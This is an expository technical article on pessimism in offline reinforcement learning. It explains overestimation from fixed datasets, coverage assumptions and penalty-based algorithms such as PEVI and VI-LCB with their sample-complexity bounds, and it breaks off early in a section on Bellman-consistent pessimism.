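# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning: theorems, deep algorithms and learned reward models

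## Learning from a fixed dataset, and why value estimates come out too high

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn to make a series of decisions that earn as much reward as possible. Usually the system learns online, by trying actions, observing the results and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the learner cannot try actions. It must produce a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results. Pessimism is a principle for doing this without relying on value estimates that are high only by chance. The learner judges each policy by a low estimate of its value that is still consistent with the data, and picks the policy whose low estimate is highest. Researchers have since applied the principle to reward models, networks that learn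 from people's comparisons to predict which outputs of an AI system people prefer.

The reasons for working offline are mostly practical. Jamieson's University of Washington lecture *Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a system that sets drug doses in intensive care. Such a system can harm patients if it explores, but hospitals have years of records of the doses doctors gave and what happened next.

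### States, actions and values

The standard formalism is the Markov decision process, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, T, d_0, r, \gamma).$$

For the intensive-care patient, S is the set of conditions (states) the patient can be in, and A is the set of doses (actions) that can be given. T gives the probability of each next condition, given the current condition and dose, and d₀ gives the probability of each condition on admission. The reward r(s, a) scores each step, for instance by how stable the patient is, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The formalism assumes that the state includes everything relevant to the future, which is rarely true of a hospital chart. Levine and colleagues suggest a partially observed version for such cases, but nearly all the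 theory uses the simpler one.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each dose in each condition. The policy that produced the records, here the doctors' habits, is the behaviour policy, π_b. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over one patient's stay, and the learner wants a policy with a high expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

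The Q-function asks for the same quantity from a particular starting point. It is the expected return if the patient is in condition s, receives dose a now, and gets whatever π prescribes from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

Nobody can read this off the records directly, because the doctors followed π_b and not π. The way round is the Bellman operator, which turns any guess Q into a new guess by looking one step ahead:

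$$(\mathcal{B}^\pi Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T,\ a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

In words, the value of a dose now is this hour's reward plus the discounted value of the patient's condition an hour later. The true Q^π is the only function that the operator leaves unchanged, and applying the operator repeatedly to any starting guess converges to it. The gap between a guess and its one-step update is the guess's Bellman error. To look for the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, the learner replaces the average over π's next action with a maximum over all next actions. The fixed point is then Q*, the value function of the optimal policy.

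With data in place of known probabilities, this becomes a series of ordinary regressions. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the standard version, fitted Q-iteration. For every record (s, a, r, s′), the algorithm computes a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), from the previous round's Q, and then fits a new Q to those targets. The reward in the target comes from the data, and the rest is the learner's own earlier estimate. Learning from one's own estimates is called bootstrapping.

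### Maximizing turns noise into overestimation

Value estimates can come out too high even for a single decision, without any bootstrapping. In an example from Jamieson's lecture, recast here in medical terms, a hospital has given treatment A to 10,000 patients, about half of whom recovered, and treatment B to one patient. B's true recovery rate is one in eight, so there is a 1/8 chance that this patient recovered and the records show a 100% success rate for B. A policy that maximizes estimated value would then give B to every future patient.

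Each estimate is unbiased on its own. Averaged over many imaginary hospitals, B's estimated rate is exactly one in eight. Choosing the highest estimate introduces bias because it favors estimates that happen to be too high, and estimates from little data have larger errors. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) works this out for rewards with Gaussian noise of variance 1, where the estimate for an action tried N times has variance 1/N. If ten actions are all worth exactly zero and each appears once in the data, the highest estimate will average about 1.5. With a hundred trials of each action, it will average about 0.15. Jin and colleagues call the effect spurious correlation, since the same noise determines both how wrong an estimate is and whether the policy acts on it.

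Neural networks make this worse because they return a value for every action, including actions that never appear in the dataset. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. They trace it to missing data, to next-state probabilities estimated from too few samples, and to training that weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs in the dataset rather than how often it would occur under the new policy. The error can make a value too high or too low, but a policy that maximizes Q favors actions whose values are too high.

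### Bootstrapping passes the error on

Suppose the records contain thousands of patients who received a standard dose in condition s and moved to condition s′. No doctor ever gave a triple dose in s′, and the network estimates its value at 90 when the true value is 10. The target for the standard dose in s uses the maximum estimated value over next actions, so it includes the 90. The network's estimate for the standard dose therefore becomes far too high, even though that dose is the best-documented action in the dataset. The next round of updates passes the error back to the condition before s.

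Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, put the argument as an inequality. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the total error after round k, that is, the distance between the current estimate and Q*. Let δₖ(s, a) be the new error that round k's regression makes. The total can be no larger than the new error plus whatever the targets already contained:

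$$\zeta_k(s,a) \;\le\; \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} \zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\Big].$$

If each repetition adds a new error of at most δ everywhere, the total error is at most δ/(1 − γ), or 100δ for the common choice γ = 0.99. The new error is small only where the regression had data to fit. Nothing in training reduces it on actions outside the dataset, and the maximum over a′ includes those actions.

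Levine and colleagues point out that only the actions are unfamiliar during training, because the algorithm evaluates Q only at states from the dataset. During deployment, the states become unfamiliar too. They illustrate the effect with a result on imitation, where the learner even has the correct action for every recorded state. If it errs with probability ε on such states, the best possible guarantee on its expected mistakes over H steps grows like H²ε, because one mistake can lead to states from which it never recovers. If it can collect correct actions for the states it reaches, the guarantee grows like Hε. With H = 100 and ε = 0.01, H²ε is 100 and Hε is 1.

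Kumar and colleagues observed this overestimation when they trained soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, on a fixed set of expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The learned Q-values were large and positive, while the policy's actual returns were negative. The returns rose at first and then collapsed as training went on. Overfitting can produce this pattern, but it should ease with more data, and larger datasets did not close the gap between Q-values and returns.

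### Why acting corrects the error

An online learner makes the same mistakes but corrects them by acting on them. If its Q-function overrates the triple dose, its policy tries the triple dose, the bad result enters the data, and the estimate comes down. Overestimation can even help, because it leads the learner to explore states and actions it knows little about. Offline, the policy never tries the action, so the learner gets no data that would correct the estimate.

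Fujimoto and colleagues tested this by training two agents with the same algorithm (DDPG, an earlier method for continuous actions) on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One agent acted in the simulator and stored everything it experienced. The other never acted and learned from the first one's store, so both trained on identical data for a million steps. The agent that never acted did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the other's stayed stable. It also did poorly when trained on a large, deliberately varied dataset. When trained on a million steps from an expert, it quickly drifted towards actions the expert never took and failed altogether.

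Ordinary algorithms do not always fail offline, though, and how bad the problem gets depends on what the data contain. Levine and colleagues note that conventional methods work reasonably well on some kinds of dataset. They cite a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further online practice still improved it considerably.

### Coverage, and what the function class can represent

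Theorists measure this with a ratio. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the dataset that falls on state s and action a, and let d^π(s, a) be how often policy π would visit that pair. Coverage of all policies, or concentrability, means that one constant C satisfies

$$\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C \quad \text{for every } s, a \text{ and every policy } \pi,$$

where the strict version applies the condition at each time step separately. Single-policy concentrability asks for the same bound for one comparison policy only, usually the optimal one.

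C can be far larger when the data must cover every policy than when it must cover only a good one. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, a 2020 paper, gives a simple example, a choice between two actions where the behaviour policy nearly always takes the good one. If it does so 999 times in 1,000, covering the good action needs a C of about 1.001. Covering every policy, including the one that always takes the bad action, needs a C of 1,000. In Chen and Jiang's guarantee for fitted Q-iteration, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to C, so covering the bad action as well requires about a thousand times more data. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, makes the same point with the game of Go. Almost every position can be reached by some policy, so even perfectly uniform data would leave C as large as the number of positions. Still, some condition of this sort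 is unavoidable. Chen and Jiang prove that if the decision process can be arbitrary, even the most favourable data distribution does not allow learning from a reasonable (polynomial) number of samples.

The other assumptions concern the function class, meaning the set of Q-functions the learner can represent. Realizability means that the class contains a good approximation of each policy's true value function, or of Q* for methods that directly target the optimal policy. Completeness means that applying the Bellman operator to any function in the class gives a function in or close to the class. Adding functions to the class never breaks realizability, but it can break completeness because the Bellman update of each added function must also be in the class or close to it.

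Realizability is enough for supervised learning, but reinforcement learning usually needs a further assumption because Bellman error can't be measured directly from the data. The average squared gap between Q(s, a) and its target equals the squared Bellman error plus a variance term caused by the randomness of the next state. Minimizing this sum wrongly penalizes functions whose values vary a lot between possible next states. To remove the variance term, the learner runs a second regression to estimate the Bellman update, which works only if the function class can represent that update.

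Che tabulates which combinations of assumptions suffice. When the data cover all policies, completeness is enough. Realizability for all policies is not enough in general under the same coverage, but it is if the data consist of whole trajectories. When the data cover only a single good policy, realizability for a single policy is not enough, and the positive results require more structure, such as rewards and transition probabilities that are linear in known features. Pessimism matters to the theory largely because it makes positive results possible under this weaker coverage.

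### The pessimism principle

For the two treatments above, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard confidence bound, puts each true recovery rate within some margin of its estimate with 95% probability. The margin is about 1.4 percentage points for A, with 10,000 patients, and about 136 points for B, where a single patient provides almost no information. A pessimistic learner subtracts each margin from its estimate. This gives about 0.49 for A and −0.36 for B, so the hospital stays with A.

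An online learner commonly adds the margin instead, as a bonus for exploration. B then scores 2.36 against A's 0.51, so the learner tries B, and with average luck it needs fewer than twenty patients to find out that B is worse. Jin and colleagues describe their penalty as the online bonus with its sign flipped. The reversal makes sense because an online learner spends only a few trials on a wrong guess and learns from them, while an offline learner adopts the wrong guess as its policy.

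The drawback is that the pessimistic hospital would have rejected B even if B had been highly effective, and would never have discovered its mistake.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theorem can establish that pessimism works for every dataset and decision process that meets its assumptions. Jin and colleagues' theorem, for instance, requires a penalty that, with high probability, is at least as large as the estimation error at every state and action simultaneously. With linear features, they can construct such a penalty and prove that it meets this requirement. For a deep network, that guarantee isn't automatic, and the proof doesn't show how to check whether a penalty computed from the network is large enough.

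Researchers can check this in a simulator by running the learned policy, averaging its returns and comparing them with the Q-values. Kumar's and Fujimoto's groups both found the overestimation this way. The same comparison can show whether a supposedly pessimistic algorithm produces low estimates, and whether its penalties are larger where its errors are larger. Low estimates alone do not make a good policy, because subtracting the same large number from every value would make them all pessimistic without changing any decision.

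*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared existing methods on several Atari games, using data from a single behaviour policy, and found that they scored below that policy. The strongest algorithms also had stable value estimates. This correlation fits the account above, but the algorithms differ in many ways, and a pessimistic method's high score could come as much from its other components as from its pessimism.

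Controlled interventions can separate these. Fujimoto's paired agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, so the gap between them had to come from which agent had collected that data. This identifies a cause of the failure but does not test the remedy. Testing pessimism in the same way requires varying the size of the penalty, or the data or rewards it responds to, while holding the rest of the algorithm fixed.

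## Theorems for subtracting an uncertainty penalty

Suppose a learner must use a set of records to make a single choice among twenty-one treatments, with no later consequences. This is a bandit problem, and the treatments are its arms. One arm has a true mean reward of 0.5 and appears 400 times in the data. The other twenty have a true mean of 0 and appear once each. Every recorded reward carries Gaussian noise with variance 1. The good arm's average has a standard error of 0.05, while each of the others is a single noisy draw, and the highest of twenty such draws is about 1.87 on average. A learner that picks the arm with the highest average will pick one with a true mean of 0 about 99.9% of the time.

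If the learner subtracts 3/√N from each average, where N is the number of times the arm appears, the good arm loses 0.15 and ends up near 0.35. Each of the others loses 3, so the learner picks one of them only if its single recorded reward was above about 3.35. The chance that this happened for any of the twenty is a little under 1%. With a multiplier of 1 instead of 3, the learner is still wrong about 78% of the time, and with 2, about 15%. These error rates are high because, although a given arm rarely gets a draw above 2, there are twenty chances for it to happen. For the same reason, the penalties in the theorems below grow with the number of states and actions, though only logarithmically.

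The example is an easy test of pessimism, because the good arm accounts for 400 of the 420 records and a learner that copied the most common choice would always be right. If we add an arm with mean 0 and 500 records, copying always fails. The pessimistic learner scores the new arm at about −0.13, far below the good arm's 0.35, so its error rate hardly changes.

Pessimism works here only if the good arm is the one with many samples. If the good arm appeared once and the twenty bad arms appeared 400 times each, the pessimistic learner would find the good arm less than 1% of the time, while picking the arm with the highest average would find it about two-thirds of the time.

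### Where the loss comes from

Jin and colleagues analyse the same problem over a sequence of decisions. They assume a fixed number of steps H, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. Each step h has its own Bellman operator, and (𝓑ₕV)(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s plus the expected value V of the next state. Take any estimates Q̂ₕ and V̂ₕ, together with the policy π̂ that the learner derives from them, and define the signed error

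$$\iota_h(s,a) = (\mathcal{B}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a) - \hat Q_h(s,a).$$

It is positive where the estimate is too low, given the learner's own values for the next step. The loss of π̂ compared with the optimal policy π\* then splits exactly into

$$V_1^{*}(s) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(s) = \underbrace{-\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\langle \hat Q_h,\, \pi^*_h - \hat\pi_h\rangle\big]}_{\text{optimization error}}.$$

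The angle brackets in the last term mean the average of Q̂ₕ under π\*'s choice of action minus its average under π̂'s. The identity follows from writing the loss as (V\* − V̂) + (V̂ − V^π̂) and expanding each difference one step at a time. The first difference equals the sum of ι along π\*'s path, plus a correction wherever the two policies choose differently. The second equals the sum of −ι along π̂'s path.

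In the bandit, the learner that picks the highest average has a spurious correlation term of about 1.87, the amount by which the winning arm's average exceeds its true mean of 0. The intrinsic uncertainty term is roughly zero, give or take 0.05, and the optimization error is 0.5 − 1.87 = −1.37. The three terms add up to 0.5, which is what the learner loses by choosing a worthless arm.

Spurious correlation is the hard term to control because π̂ favors state-action pairs where ι is most negative. The optimal policy does not depend on the data, so it has no such tendency. The optimization error can't be positive if π̂ always takes the action with the highest Q̂.

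### Pessimistic value iteration

The algorithm that Jin and colleagues propose, pessimistic value iteration or PEVI, works backwards from the last step. It sets the value after step H to zero and then, for h = H, H − 1, and so on down to 1, does the following:

1. Estimate the Bellman update of V̂ₕ₊₁ from the data. Call the result 𝓑̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁.
2. Compute an uncertainty penalty Γₕ(s, a) for every state and action.
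3. Subtract the penalty, and clip the result so that it lies between 0 and H − h + 1, the most reward that the remaining steps could pay. This is Q̂ₕ.
4. Let π̂ₕ take the action with the highest Q̂ₕ in each state, and let V̂ₕ be the value of that action.

The penalty has to satisfy one condition. With probability at least 1 − ξ,

$$\big|(\hat{\mathcal{B}}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a) - (\mathcal{B}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a)\big| \le \Gamma_h(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s, a \text{ and } h \text{ at once.}$$

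Only the error of a single step enters here, and only for the value functions that the algorithm itself produces. If the condition holds, then

$$V_1^{*}(s) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(s) \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1) + \Gamma_2(s_2,a_2) + \dots + \Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\big].$$

The loss is at most twice the penalty, summed along the path that the optimal policy would take.

When the condition holds, the estimated update lies within Γₕ of the true one, so subtracting Γₕ gives a value between 𝓑ₕV̂ₕ₊₁ − 2Γₕ and 𝓑ₕV̂ₕ₊₁. Clipping keeps the value in this range because 𝓑ₕV̂ₕ₊₁ lies between 0 and H − h + 1. Raising a negative estimate to zero still leaves it at or below the true update, and the upper limit never applies. So 0 ≤ ιₕ ≤ 2Γₕ at every state and action. The spurious correlation term in the decomposition is then minus a sum of nonnegative numbers, so it is at most zero. The optimization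 error is also at most zero, because π̂ takes the highest-valued action. This leaves the intrinsic uncertainty, which is at most twice the expected penalties along π\*'s path.

The factor of two arises because chance and the penalty can both lower the good arm's score. In the bandit, the good arm's average could be 0.15 too low by chance, and the learner then subtracts another 0.15. The arm's score could fall to 0.2, and an arm truly worth 0.2 might beat it, for a loss of 0.3. In the example, all twenty-one errors stay within 3/√N with probability about 94.5%. When they do, the theorem limits the loss to 0.3, and since the only possible losses are 0 and 0.5, the learner must have chosen correctly. The true error rate is just under 1%, well below the remaining 5.5%, because errors larger than 3/√N often don't lead to a wrong choice.

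PEVI also stops errors like the triple dose's inflated value in the hospital example from spreading backwards. With finitely many states and actions, PEVI gives an action that never appears in the data a penalty at least as large as any value it could have. The triple dose's low estimate is therefore zero, so the maximum falls on a dose doctors used, and the inflated value never reaches the target for the hour before.

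The bound contains no coverage constant, and Jin and colleagues do not assume any coverage. If the optimal path is missing from the data, the penalties along it are large, and the theorem still holds but its bound is too large to guarantee anything useful. They assume that, given the recorded state and action, the recorded rewards and next states came from the same decision process in which the policy will act. The actions can come from any source, including a policy that changed over time or an adversary. Hospital records could violate the assumption. If doctors gave high doses to patients who looked worse in some way that the chart omits, high doses would look harmful in the records, and no penalty for small counts would correct that.

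### Linear decision processes

To use the theorem, one has to construct a penalty and prove that it meets the condition. Jin and colleagues do this for linear decision processes, in which both the expected reward and the next-state probabilities are linear in a known vector of d features, φ(s, a). In these processes the Bellman update of any function is linear in φ, so completeness holds without a separate assumption.

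The algorithm estimates the update by ridge regression, that is, least squares with a small charge for large coefficients. From n recorded episodes it computes, at each step,

$$\Lambda_h = I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(s_h^i,a_h^i)\,\phi(s_h^i,a_h^i)^{\top}, \qquad \Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta \sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top} \Lambda_h^{-1} \phi(s,a)}.$$

Λₕ measures how much data there is in each direction of feature space. The penalty is elliptical because feature vectors with equal penalties form an ellipsoid, stretched along the directions where data are plentiful. If each state-action pair has its own feature, the formula reduces to β/√(N + 1), essentially the penalty from the bandit. With shared features, an action that never appears in the data can still get a small penalty if its features are combinations of ones that appear often. In Bayesian terms, the square root is the standard deviation of the predicted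 update under a Gaussian prior and unit noise. Its square is approximately twice the information that one more observation at (s, a) would provide about the regression coefficients.

Jin and colleagues prove that the penalty is large enough when β is a constant times dH, times the square root of a logarithm. One factor of √d in β is needed only because V̂ₕ₊₁ depends on the same records that the regression at step h uses, so the proof has to cover every function that V̂ₕ₊₁ could have been. Using a separate part of the data for each step removes that √d, but each regression then has only n/H episodes, which increases the penalty by a factor of √H. Splitting the data therefore gives a smaller penalty when H is smaller than d.

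Suppose now that the data cover the optimal policy, meaning that in every direction Λₕ grows at least in proportion to n times the optimal policy's own use of that direction. The average of the square root along the optimal path is then at most of order √(d/n). Multiplying by β and adding up over H steps gives

$$V_1^{*}(s) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(s) \;\lesssim\; d^{3/2} H^2 / \sqrt{n},$$

where ≲ hides constants and logarithms. To halve the loss, one needs four times the data. Directions that only bad policies use don't appear in the condition. Nor does the behaviour policy have to be good, and the learned policy can do much better than the data it came from. If transitions are deterministic, the bound depends only on how often the data contain each step of the one optimal path. A thousand more records of a bad action leave it where it was.

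Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm there is a linear process and a dataset on which its expected loss, divided by the sum of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) along the optimal path, is at least some fixed constant. The hard cases are effectively bandit problems. The first action determines the probability of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Otherwise the process stays in a state that gives no reward. The algorithm has to tell apart two actions with slightly different probabilities, and the number of records limits how well any method can do that. An algorithm can therefore eliminate spurious correlation but not intrinsic uncertainty.

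The two bounds have the same form but differ by the factor β. With d = 100 and H = 100, β is 10,000 before constants and logarithms, while no value can exceed 100. The penalty used in the proof would therefore exceed the largest possible value until the data contained about 10,000 observations in the relevant direction. A practitioner would surely use a smaller multiplier, but the proof would then no longer show that the penalty is large enough. The lower bound does not settle whether rules other than pessimism, including optimistic ones, can do equally well in the worst case.

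### From expert data to mixed data

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, ask how the loss depends on the policy that collected the data. They study the tabular case, with finitely many states and actions, and measure coverage by single-policy concentrability for the optimal policy. This is the smallest constant C\* that bounds d\*/μ everywhere, where d\* is the optimal policy's visit distribution and μ is the data distribution. C\* is 1 when an optimal expert produced the data, and it rises as other behaviour enters the dataset.

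Their algorithm, value iteration with lower confidence bounds (VI-LCB), is PEVI's counterpart for discounted problems. It estimates rewards and next-state probabilities by counting, and at every round it subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/((1 − γ)√N(s, a)), where 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible value. A rough version of the rate follows from the twice-the-penalty bound. A dataset of n transitions contains the pair (s, a) about nμ(s, a) times, which is at least nd\*(s, a)/C\*. With S states and a deterministic optimal policy, the average penalty over the optimal policy's visits is therefore at most about

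$$\sum_{s} d^*(s)\,\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{n\,d^*(s)}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{n}},$$

because the square roots of S probabilities add up to at most √S. Summing over time multiplies this by another 1/(1 − γ). Rashidinejad and colleagues also give each round of the algorithm its own share of the data, which makes the proof easier but the counts smaller, and they arrive at a loss of order √(SC\*/((1 − γ)⁵n)). The number of actions enters only through a logarithm.

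This is the 1/√n rate. When an expert supplied all the data, plain imitation achieves the much faster rate of 1/n. With 100 states and a million records, S/n is 0.0001 while √(S/n) is 0.01, ignoring constants and the horizon. It is usually unclear how expert the data are, so Rashidinejad and colleagues ask whether one pessimistic algorithm can achieve the right rate in both situations without taking C\* as an input.

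For problems with several states but only one decision (contextual bandits), it can. The loss is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,(C^*-1)}{n}} + \frac{S}{n},$$

and they prove a lower bound of the same form. The S/n part comes from states where the data never show the optimal action, since no method can recommend it there except by luck. Elsewhere, when C\* is close to 1, the optimal action nearly always has far more records than its rivals and hence a much smaller penalty, so the pessimistic learner picks it. The exceptions are states where rivals have a comparable number of records, and the total weight of those states is at most of order C\* − 1. That is why the slow term vanishes as the data approach expert quality. Copying the most common action in each state is no substitute. For any C\* between 1 and 2 there are problems where its loss never falls below C\* − 1, however much data it gets.

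The answer is different with a single state. If the best arm makes up more than half of the data, copying the most common arm has a loss that shrinks exponentially in n. Pessimism can match this only with a very large multiplier, which makes the penalty outweigh the rewards so that the learner picks the arm with the most data. With a multiplier of zero, the learner picks the arm with the highest average reward. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single multiplier is optimal for both C\* = 1.5 and C\* = 6.

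For full decision processes, they prove the fast rate, S/((1 − γ)⁴n), only when C\* − 1 is itself of order 1/n up to logarithms, which means the number of non-expert records can hardly grow with the dataset. Between that case and clearly mixed data, their upper and lower bounds do not match. They conjecture that VI-LCB is optimal there as well, but confirm this only in a three-step example. A general proof is harder because the penalized value of an action now includes estimates of later values, so having many more records of the optimal action than of the others no longer guarantees that the algorithm chooses it.

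Data for long tasks rarely stay in the nearly expert range, so even coverage of a single policy can be hard to achieve. If doctors choose the optimal dose 90% of the time, and each departure leads to conditions that the optimal policy would never reach, only about 0.5% of episodes are still on the optimal path after 50 decisions. With the ratio taken at each step separately, C\* is then about 194.

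### Q-learning and the sharpest tabular rates

VI-LCB builds a model of the decision process, in that it stores an estimate of every next-state probability. Q-learning does without a model and adjusts one Q-value for each record it reads. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to this adjustment. When the algorithm meets the pair (s, a) at step h for the N-th time, it sets

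$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta_N)\,Q_h(s,a) + \eta_N\big\{r + V_{h+1}(s') - b_N\big\},$$

where the learning rate η_N and the penalty b_N depend on the count. One pass through the data is enough. For a loss of at most ε, the method needs on the order of H⁶SC\*/ε² transitions, which is H² times more than the best possible. For a task of 100 steps, that is a factor of 10,000.

A second version reduces the noise in the updates. It keeps a reference value function, estimates the reference's average over next states from many records, and uses individual records only for the small difference between the current values and the reference. This lowers the data requirement to H⁴SC\*/ε² + H⁵SC\*/ε, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors once ε is below 1/H.

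Model-based methods can now reach the optimum without that restriction. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep VI-LCB but change its penalty. The original, based on Hoeffding's inequality, assumes that the value of the next state could vary over its whole possible range. Theirs, based on Bernstein's inequality, uses the estimated variance of the next state's value:

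$$b(s,a;V) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P_{s,a}}(V)}{N(s,a)}} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,N(s,a)}.$$

If all the likely next states are worth about the same, errors in their probabilities hardly matter, and the main part of the variance-based penalty is close to zero. Over a long path, the total penalty is much smaller than with the Hoeffding penalty, which uses the maximum variance at every step. The variances of the individual steps add up to the variance of the total return, so they can't all be near their maximum.

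For discounted problems, the algorithm also reuses the whole dataset in every round instead of dividing it up. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that this is crucial for the optimal rate but makes the proof much harder, because the estimated probabilities and the estimated values depend on the same records. The proof handles this dependence by comparing the algorithm with versions of itself that leave out part of the data. Together the two changes reduce the requirement from SC\*/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) to SC\*/((1 − γ)³ε²).

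For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the results compare as follows, in transitions and without constants or logarithms.

| Method | Transitions needed for a loss of at most ε | Where the rate is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Q-learning (Shi and colleagues) | H⁶SC\*/ε² | nowhere |
| The same with variance reduction (Shi and colleagues) | H⁴SC\*/ε² + H⁵SC\*/ε | ε up to 1/H |
| VI-LCB with the Bernstein penalty (Li and colleagues) | H⁴SC\*/ε² | every ε up to H |

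The last column matters because some earlier guarantees are optimal only for enormous datasets. In Li and colleagues' comparison, variance-reduced Q-learning reaches the optimal rate only after about H⁶SC\* transitions, and an earlier model-based method only after H⁹SC\*. For H = 100 steps, these thresholds are 10¹²SC\* and 10¹⁸SC\*. VI-LCB with the Bernstein penalty has no such threshold.

Li and colleagues state their bounds with a clipped constant, slightly smaller than C\*, that caps the optimal policy's visit probability at 1/S before taking the ratio. Their lower bound matches their upper bound in terms of this constant. The lower bound doesn't contradict the 1/n rate for expert data, because the clipped constant can equal 1 even when the data are far from expert.

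The learner does not need an accurate model. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9, C\* = 2 and a tolerated loss of 1 out of a possible 10, the formula gives a sample size of about two million transitions. The model has ten million next-state probabilities, so most of the estimates must be poor. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as reliable learning from a model estimate that is "completely off". Learning still works because the learner needs good estimates only around the optimal path, and the penalty keeps it from acting on the others.

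These rates still require a lot of data. For 100 steps, 100 states, C\* = 2 and a tolerated loss of 1 out of 100, H⁴SC\*/ε² is 20 billion transitions. That figure is for the hardest problem with those parameters, and real problems may be much easier. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that all such results share this limitation, because their bounds don't separate easy decision processes and behaviour policies from hard ones. It also notes that when the data cover every state and action, a plain estimate with no penalty already achieves the optimal rate for that setting.

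Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any model-free method, such as Q-learning, can be optimal for every dataset size while still using less memory than model-based methods.

All of these algorithms penalize each state and action separately, which can make the total estimate lower than the data require because it assumes that every error goes the wrong way at once. In *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) look for the least pessimistic estimate of long-run average reward that is still safe, given a single unbroken record of states and actions. Their estimate is a policy's lowest average reward over all decision processes that, judged as a whole, fit the record closely enough. The probability that a policy turns out worse than its estimate falls exponentially with the length of the record, and no estimate that is less pessimistic achieves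 the same exponential rate. However, finding the lowest reward is NP-hard in general, and the running time of their method grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

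## Theorems for choosing the worst value function that fits the data

Taking the worst case for each action separately can discard what the learner knows about how the actions' values are related. Suppose one of two bacteria is causing a hospital outbreak. Drug L kills one and drug R kills the other, but no test can tell the bacteria apart, and the drugs are dangerous together. No patient has received either drug yet. The function class contains two value functions. One gives L a value of 1 and R a value of 0, and the other reverses these values.

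A learner that lowers each value separately, as PEVI does, assigns 0 to both L and R because either drug might be worth 0. Its low estimate is therefore 0 for every policy that uses them, even though the drugs can't both be useless. If the hospital gives L with probability p and R otherwise, it cures a share p of its patients under one value function and 1 − p under the other. The smaller share is largest at p = ½, so a learner that takes the worst case over whole functions gives a coin flip between the drugs a low estimate of 0.5, which is also its true value whichever bacterium is responsible. If a well-documented older treatment cured 40% of patients, the first learner would choose it and the second would flip the coin.

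*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into an algorithm for long sequences of decisions. The algorithm relies heavily on the function class. For example, if the class also contained a function that assigns both drugs a value of 0, the coin flip's low estimate would be 0 too.

### Which value functions fit the data

A value function fits a policy π if its Bellman error on the data is small. To estimate that error, Xie and colleagues define

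$$\mathcal{L}(f', f, \pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \big(f'(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s',\pi)\big)^2,$$

where f(s′, π) is the average of f over the actions π might take in s′. The function f supplies the targets and f′ tries to predict them. The estimated Bellman error of f is

$$\mathcal{E}(f,\pi) = \mathcal{L}(f,f,\pi) - \min_{f' \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{L}(f',f,\pi).$$

Subtracting the minimum, which comes from the second regression, removes the variance term. Take an action that gives no reward now and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, and ignore discounting. The correct function assigns the action a value of 5 and misses its target by 5 on every record, so 𝓛(f, f, π) is 25. A wrong function might assign 5 to both next states and 7 to the action. Its targets are always 5, so it misses them by 2 and its 𝓛(f, f, π) is 4. Without the subtraction, the wrong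 function would appear to fit better. No prediction fits the correct function's targets better than a constant 5, so the minimum is also 25 and the estimated error is 0. For the wrong function, a constant 5 matches every target, so the minimum is 0 and the estimated error stays at 4.

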